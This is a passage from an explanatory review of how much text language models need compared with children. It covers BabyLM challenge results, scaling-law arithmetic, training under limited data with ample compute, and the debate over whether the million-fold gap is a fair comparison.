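The word limit capped the size of the training text but not how many times a model could go through it. ELC-BERT went through its 100 million words more than 450 times and its 10 million words more than 2,000 times, for totals of at least 45 billion and 20 billion words. In the call for papers, the organizers had deliberately set no limit on epochs, because small-scale training needs several passes to work well and people, too, can return to what they remember hearing. After the first round, they conceded that hundreds of passes are not plausible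 for a child and don't help a university group with a small budget.

Rereading a text adds no information to it, so ELC-BERT's score shows that 100 million words contain enough evidence to learn most of the grammar BLiMP tests, at least for that network. But it doesn't show that any learner could learn it from hearing the words once, as children mostly do.

The 2024 results confirmed that computation mattered. Mueller and colleagues found that models trained with more computation had higher average scores on the text tests, after allowing for differences in track and network design.

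A later cap, described by Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (2025), now limits a model in the 10-million-word track to reading 100 million words in total, and a model in any other track to a billion. If the training text uses the track's full word allowance, the model can read it ten times. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that there is still no limit on the computation spent on each word.

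### Results under the cap

The 2025 round was smaller, with 32 models. The organizers gave separate prizes for scores on the language tasks and for human-likeness. They measured human-likeness by comparing models with people on reading times, the endings they give to invented words and the order in which they learn words. The baselines included a GPT-2 and GPT-BERTs retrained under the new rules.

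| Model | Words | Task score | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (baseline) | 100M | 55.4 | 17.1 |
| GPT-BERT (baseline, equal mix of tasks) | 100M | 62.7 | 24.2 |
| Simple Diffusion (task winner) | 100M | 58.4 | 12.6 |
| CLASS-IT (human-likeness winner) | 100M | 52.9 | 20.4 |
| GPT-2 (baseline) | 10M | 49.1 | 19.8 |
| GPT-BERT (baseline, equal mix of tasks) | 10M | 57.3 | 13.4 |
| AMLM-Hard-Decay (task winner) | 10M | 58.3 | 8.4 |
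| MoEP (human-likeness winner) | 10M | 53.2 | 31.5 |

Neither winner matched the previous year's method when trained on 100 million words. With 10 million, AMLM-Hard-Decay beat that method by a point by concentrating on hiding the words that were hardest for the model to predict. MoEP, which divides the work among specialized parts of the network, was far more human-like than any baseline.

Charpentier and colleagues found that task scores and human-likeness scores rose together in most tracks, and they conclude that the methods that raise task scores also produce better models of human language processing. But both task winners were less human-like than a plain GPT-2, so the engineering and scientific aims still conflict.

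The link between computation and score also weakened in 2025, and was positive only in the interaction track. The organizers take this as a sign that good methods can beat greater computation. But a cap on how much text models read narrows the differences in computation between entries, so one would expect a weaker link even if computation matters as much as before.

The 2026 round kept the limit of ten passes. One entry, *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), describes models that learn how to divide words into pieces during training instead of using a fixed division. With 100 million words, the better of its models scored 78.2 on BLiMP, against 74.7 for the organizers' GPT-2 baseline, and 55.4 on EWoK, not far above chance. In 2023 the organizers had thought human-level results were likely "very soon, possibly within the next few years". In Bazin and colleagues' September 2026 comparison,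 the best BLiMP score from 100 million words was still that of GPT-BERT, a 2024 model that predates the limit.

### Testing the explanations for the gap

If children's efficiency comes from something that text lacks, better training on text may not be enough. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, Frank (2023) offers three explanations. Evolution may have given infants some knowledge of objects and people, or brains that acquire it quickly. Children connect words with what they see, hear and touch. And much of the language they hear comes from people who are interacting with them, often in simplified sentences. Frank adds that part of the gap may come from the tests, since children typically get simple tasks with plenty of help while models get complex ones.

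Adding images to the training data has helped little so far. In 2023, Theodor Amariucai and Warstadt trained a model on images and text, and it only marginally beat the baselines in the 10-million-word track. Three teams entered the 2024 image track, none beat the baselines, and the organizers awarded no prize. The only entry in 2025 did worse than both baselines on text and on images. A paper at that year's workshop presented a model that adjusts how much it relies on the image for each word, and this model did beat the baselines. The paper argued that the competition's ready-made image data was limiting models' performance.

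These results are weak evidence about whether sight helps children. Half of the words in the organizers' image dataset are photo captions, whereas a toddler hears people talk about things that may be out of view or that they mentioned a moment ago. The captions also leave less room in the word budget for dialogue and stories, so a poor grammar score need not mean that the images were useless.

There is even less evidence about sound. Warstadt contributed to WhisBERT, a 2023 entry that learned from both audio and text. Audio includes the melody and rhythm of speech (prosody), which writing leaves out. But the team reported that they had not trained the model for long enough, so its scores do not show whether prosody helps.

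The 2025 interaction track tested Frank's third explanation. A larger model acts as a teacher and may correct or grade what the model in training, the student, writes, but may not share its internal probabilities. The student can receive at most 100 million words and write at most 100 million of its own. In the organizers' baseline, a GPT-2 model continues a passage, and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters rewrites the continuation to make it more grammatical, coherent and relevant. The student trains on the corrected text and is then trained to favor the teacher's version over its own. In the winning entry, BLM, the student completes stories and receives a grade for coherence, readability and creativity.

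The GPT-2 with a teacher scored 54.1 on the tasks, slightly below the GPT-2 trained on text alone (55.4), but it was more human-like (20.4 against 17.1). BLM was barely better on either measure. Charpentier and colleagues accept that interaction is not yet as effective as plain pretraining. Still, grading a story is very different from how parents respond to a child who wants something, and the organizers' student did not share a situation with its teacher.

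Another approach is to give the network a head start before training it on language, loosely as evolution may have done for infants. In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) first trained GPT-2-style models on piano music, protein sequences, artificial grammars or cellular automata (rows of cells that change according to simple rules). They then trained the models on English, Dutch and Chinese text from the BabyLM collection. Music and the artificial grammars helped most with predicting the next word. With the best head starts, a model matched the final accuracy of one without a head start using about 60 percent as many training tokens, including those from the first stage.

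The improvement in prediction didn't carry over to tests of grammar and understanding, where most effects were inconsistent and around one percentage point. Training first on English Wikipedia worked better than training first on any kind of non-language data. It's also doubtful that the models learned much useful structure from this data, because even random numbers improved prediction a little, and artificial grammars with rules taken from analyzed English sentences helped no more than piano music did. Veitsman and colleagues conclude that non-language data can partly replace language for learning to predict words, but not reliably for learning language more broadly.

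### A thousand days of speech

The most detailed attempt to recreate a child's input is the Princeton study that was in the news in November 2026. Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) had described it in March in *The Richness of Experience*. They recorded 15 American families for 12 to 14 hours a day and have so far built models for eight of the infants. The automatic transcripts contain 6 to 27 million words per child, so all eight models learned from far less than the BabyLM limit.

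Raviv and colleagues trained the models on clean speech synthesized from the transcripts rather than on the original recordings, which contain echoes and household noise. One part of the network learns to divide this speech into units of 20 milliseconds, and another learns to predict the next unit. When a sequence of units becomes reliably predictable, the model adds it to its dictionary. The nightly repetition covers a limited amount of speech from earlier days, mostly recent ones. This is much closer to human memory than 450 passes through the same text, and gives some support to the organizers' original argument for allowing repetition.

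The match between the models' vocabularies and the children's is less impressive than it looks. Three settings (the amount of rehearsal, the number of updates per hour and the learning rate) account for the differences in pace between children, so the match comes at least partly from fitting the model to the child. The two vocabularies also measure different things. Parents reported which words their child understood or said, whereas a model can add a word to its dictionary without any information about its meaning. The study provides good evidence only that a child's surroundings contain enough speech for learning the sounds of words.

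### The 2026 retrospective

Bazin and colleagues ask what this kind of research has shown about how infants learn syntax. They compared published scores from nine sets of studies, including the BabyLM winners and the miniBERTas, and ran no new experiments. No model trained on 100 million words or less consistently reached human level on any test of syntax. Most of the learning took place within the first 10 million words. Models that fill in hidden words did better than those that predict the next word.

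Training on text closer to what children hear made no consistent difference. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children did as well on BLiMP as ones trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. In another study, a mixture of mostly speech worked better than Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues argue that if these networks learned as infants do, more childlike input should affect the result, so networks and infants probably learn in different ways.

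They also conclude that BabyLM has not refuted the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, and add that the organizers never claimed it had. They don't think the models' failures prove that innate grammar is necessary, either. They agree with Warstadt and Bowman on both points.

The argument from realistic text is more disputable. BLiMP's artificial sentences may miss what a model gains from training on speech addressed to children. But Bazin and colleagues acknowledge that children in some communities hear very little such speech, so it isn't clear how much difference it should make. The organizers can accept that networks and infants learn differently, since the competition began from that observation. They plan to add features of a child's situation to the models and find out which ones reduce the need for data. The evidence so far indicates that replacing Wikipedia with conversation does not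 reduce it.

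## The gap and progress through scaling

While BabyLM entrants worked with a fixed amount of text, the large AI companies kept adding more. Scaling means enlarging the network, its training text and the computation spent on training. *Bigger is not always better*, which Warstadt wrote with Ethan Wilcox and seven others, is about the drawbacks of this approach. Wilcox and colleagues accept that scaling has been "largely beneficial" for language applications, and they don't predict that it will stop working. They want models trained on a human amount of text "alongside the current scaling paradigm". Warstadt makes a similarly limited claim for his earlier position paper with Bowman, which he describes as an argument that data-limited models are valuable to cognitive science.

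### Larger models and human reading

People read predictable words faster than unpredictable ones. Surprisal theory makes this precise by giving each word a number that measures how unexpected it is:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | the words before it)

A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. According to the theory, each extra bit adds the same amount of reading time. Researchers test this by checking how well a language model's probabilities predict people's reading times on the same text.

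Models that were better at predicting text used to be better at predicting reading times too. Wilcox and colleagues report that this trend has reversed for recent models, citing a 2023 study by Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler and a 2024 study by Cory Shain and others. In another 2023 paper, Oh and Schuler followed models through training and found that most predicted reading times best after about two billion tokens, then got worse. That is roughly 1.5 billion words, which is 15 times what a child hears while growing up but a tiny fraction of the text used to train Llama 3. The result is therefore evidence against using very large training sets to predict reading times, but it doesn't support stopping at 100 million words.

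One explanation is that large models are better than people at predicting rare words. Suppose a reader would give an unusual surname a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming next, while a model trained on many examples of the name gives it a 1 in 4 chance. The surprisal is about 10 bits for the reader and 2 for the model, so the model's surprisal predicts fast reading at a word where the person slows down. Large models also memorize long passages, which readers rarely do. Wilcox and colleagues think network size and the amount of training text both contribute, so the mismatch is only partly a result of the data-efficiency gap.

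Large training sets also make it harder to draw conclusions about innate grammar. Text from the internet probably includes linguistics textbooks and articles that print the disputed constructions and explain which versions are wrong. Companies often keep their training text secret, and even public collections are hard to search. GPT-5.4 may therefore have scored over 90 percent on the classic constructions because its training text included these explanations. Researchers can rule this out for a model trained on a collection small enough to inspect.

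### The price of working at scale

The largest training projects cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Wilcox and colleagues argue that this leaves the work to a few large companies and makes even those companies cautious, because failed experiments are expensive. If everyone who can afford to train a leading model backs the methods most likely to succeed, the field may stagnate. Small models would let more people try unusual ideas cheaply. They would also help speakers of languages that don't have enough written text to scale up the training data.

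This argument about incentives is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how many good ideas have gone untried because training is expensive. The data-efficiency gap also hasn't stopped large models from becoming more capable. By late 2026, models trained on trillions of tokens had settled open problems in mathematics.

Their success also does not show that the gap has closed, since a model can surpass every human mathematician while needing far more text than a child to learn English. Michael Frank, the psychologist whose explanations for the gap BabyLM has begun to test, told *MIT Technology Review* in August 2026 that recent progress was "amazing". But he said that toddlers begin to produce sentences after hearing 10 to 30 million words, whereas GPT-2 trained on 30 million words is "a nonsense generator" (Wilkins, 2026, *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*).

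That remark is about generated text, which has to make sense as well as be grammatical. The BabyLM scores showed that a small model can learn a good deal of grammar but little about the world.

### Would a larger network need less text?

Larger networks generally need less text to reach the same prediction error, so one might hope to close the gap by building a large enough network. The best-known scaling law, a formula for predicting a model's error, comes from a 2022 paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind. People usually call it the Chinchilla law, after the model in that paper:

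error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that remains however large N and D become, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the error from the network's limited size, and the third is the error from the limited amount of training text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E, A, B, α and β from many training runs.

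The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D. A developer with a fixed budget gets the lowest error by balancing the two terms so that

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

In such a compute-optimal model, the error due to network size is β/α times the error due to limited text. Now let N grow without limit. The network term disappears, so the text term can grow to 1 + β/α times its old value before the total error is back where it started. The amount of text can therefore shrink by a factor of

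(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the 2022 estimates, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this comes to a factor of about 8.5. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula in 2024, using data recovered from the original paper, and got values of about 0.35 and 0.37, which give a factor of about 7. E, A and B have dropped out, so the factor is the same for compute-optimal models of every size. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, puts the factor at about 10.

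The saving is larger for a model that isn't compute-optimal. Small models are cheaper to run, so developers often train them on much more text than the formula recommends. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was trained on almost 2,000 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 for a compute-optimal model. By the two sets of estimates, a network of unlimited size could match Llama's error with roughly 50 to 170 times less text. But even that would be about 700 to 2,000 times the number of words a child hears.

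By this formula, enlarging the network can't close a gap of three to five orders of magnitude. But a child doesn't have to match Llama's error on web pages, and the gap in grammar is smaller. The original RoBERTa needed 10 to 300 times as much data as a child gets to reach the adult score on filler-gap dependencies, so cutting the data needed by a factor of seven or eight would matter much more there. It's unknown whether grammar would benefit that much, because the formula averages over all the words in a text, and most of them are easy to predict without knowing anything about filler-gap dependencies.

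The formula also describes only the kind of training used to fit it, in which a standard network reads fresh text once. Another training method can have different exponents or need a different formula. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a different formula works better when models reread a small text. The Chinchilla law adds its terms together, which implies that extra text reduces the error by the same amount in a small network as in a large one. In the paper's experiments, with networks of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters and 100 to 400 million tokens of text, larger networks benefited more. The paper proposes a law in which the value of extra text depends on the size of the network. When fitted to the runs with up to 300 million tokens, this law's predictions of the error at 400 million were typically off by 0.006, compared with 0.031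 for the Chinchilla law.

### Little text and ample computation

Developers now have a commercial reason to study data efficiency. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that each year web text grows by 3 percent while the computation spent on pretraining grows fourfold. They asked how good a model one can train on a fixed amount of text with unlimited computation. Their main experiments used 200 million tokens, or about 150 million words, close to the BabyLM allowance.

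Training repeatedly on the same text and enlarging the network helped at first, but the models then fit their training text too closely and got worse at predicting new text. A network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Much stronger weight decay solved this problem. Weight decay is a standard technique that discourages memorization by slightly shrinking a network's parameters, its adjustable numbers, at every training step. The best setting for the largest networks was about 30 times the usual one. Kim and colleagues then averaged the predictions of several networks trained from different random starting points, a technique called ensembling.

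| Method | Estimated lowest error | Text the standard method would need to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 3.75 | 200M tokens |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited network size | 3.43 | 2.29 times as much |
| The same with unlimited ensembling | 3.17 | 5.17 times as much |

The last two rows are extrapolations to networks and ensembles that nobody can build. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained, five networks of 1.4 billion parameters each, cut the data needed by a factor of 3.75. The saving seemed to stay about the same in further runs with up to 1.6 billion tokens, although they warn that these estimates are noisy. Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but they also trained a single 300-million-parameter network on the original text mixed with text generated by an ensemble of eight such networks. The single network kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement.

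Xu and colleagues added another technique to strong weight decay. Their networks predict the next word both from the normal text and from a copy in which some words are hidden, a combination similar to GPT-BERT's. The researchers estimate that this helps about as much as training on 1.3 times as much text. The effect on the networks' abilities is less clear. The largest gain was on a set of yes-or-no questions, where the score rose from 45 to 55 percent, but guessing would score 50.

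These methods depend less on repeated passes through the training text than the early BabyLM winners did. Kim and colleagues trained their best single networks for 8 or 16 passes. ELC-BERT was trained for hundreds, but Wilcox and colleagues, in a follow-up to the first BabyLM round, found that most of the benefit came in the first 20. The later BabyLM limit of ten passes may therefore hold entrants back less than it seems to.

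A five-fold saving is a substantial engineering gain but a small part of a thousand-fold gap. It was measured against a particular way of training, mainly by prediction error. Neither team tested grammar on anything like BLiMP, so we can learn little from the results about how close the models come to children in grammar, the ability Warstadt cares most about.

Kim and colleagues report a much larger reduction in training data for mathematics. Eight networks given several passes through 4 billion tokens of mathematical text averaged 40.6 percent on three tests, slightly more than the 39.2 percent of a network given 73 billion tokens. But all of them started from a Llama model that had already read trillions of tokens. The experiment therefore shows that a trained model can learn a new subject from much less text than usual, but not that it could have learned language from less.

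### Is the comparison fair?

The size of the gap became the subject of a wider argument in June 2026. In his essay, Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while a leading model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions. He calls the difference "close to a million fold". By his figures, the ratio is 50,000 for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens and 500,000 for one trained on 100 trillion, so a million is at the upper end of the range. He concludes that people are on a different scaling curve from current models.

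Patel applies the same argument to other skills. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while companies pay hundreds of experts to produce examples that teach a model a single office task. Yet he doesn't think this inefficiency makes models unprofitable. A company trains a model once and can spread the cost over billions of sessions, while each human worker has to learn separately and can work on only one thing at a time.

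Warstadt's research supports Patel's starting point, that models have needed far more language than people. It doesn't address driving, office work or profits. Spreading the cost of training over many users makes a model cheaper per session but no better as evidence about children. It also works only where enough text exists to train the model, which isn't the case for most of the world's languages.

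*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, rejects the comparison. It appeared shortly before Patel's essay and opens with a figure by Warstadt and colleagues. The post argues that a child who hears a new word already knows about objects, people and actions, while a new network starts with none of this knowledge. To show how much prior knowledge matters, it cites a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple video game. This increased the time players needed to finish it from less than two minutes to more than twenty.

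The post also notes that children hear words while seeing, touching and moving. It argues that this sensory and physical experience, counted as tokens, may equal or exceed a leading model's training text. Patel instead estimates it at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, about a thousandth of his figure for a leading model's training text. Words are a fairly natural unit for counting language, but there is no agreed way to divide what a child sees into units, so neither estimate can settle the disagreement.

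Patel and the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who commented on the post, reply that blind people and deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else. This makes it unlikely that the amount of sensory data explains human efficiency. Patel adds that deaf people who communicate by signing and reading take in far less than 200 million tokens of language, but he gives no measurements, and signed conversation also counts as language input.

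Warstadt and Bowman had already listed sight, interaction and larger networks among the advantages people have over models. They therefore agree with the post that a ratio of word counts doesn't compare learning algorithms alone. But the post treats knowledge supplied by evolution as a reason to discount the gap, while linguists disagree about whether children have such knowledge of language. If children need fewer words because they are born expecting sentences to have a certain structure, the nativists are right, and the gap is part of their evidence.

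Much of the rest of the post is about ways to learn more from the same data. It describes a 2025 study in which Yang and others trained a model to write new documents related to those in its training text, then trained another model on the new documents and the original text. This achieved up to about 60 percent of the improvement in question answering that came from having 20 times as much original text. In a 2026 study by Lee and others, training a model on cellular automata before language made it learn language 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast, and worked better than starting with ten times as much web text. Veitsman and colleagues found instead that extra language helped more than automata.

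The post concludes that most further savings in data will require more computation. Kim and colleagues' ensembles fit that pattern, as do ELC-BERT's hundreds of passes over its training data. Byrnes objects that such tricks are useful to engineers but irrelevant to a comparison with people. In his view, a fair test would give an existing general-purpose algorithm the equivalent of 18 years of varied experience and then 30 hours of driving lessons. He says no known algorithm would pass. The post's author replied by giving 60 percent odds that a much larger version of an existing system could learn to drive from about two years of driving experience.

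Nobody has run that experiment for driving, but BabyLM comes close for language by fixing the number of words. GPT-BERT's near-adult score on BLiMP suggests that better training has closed much of the gap in grammar, though with far more repetition than a child gets. Patel's million-fold ratio doesn't reflect that progress because it counts all the text a model reads, regardless of what the model learns from it.
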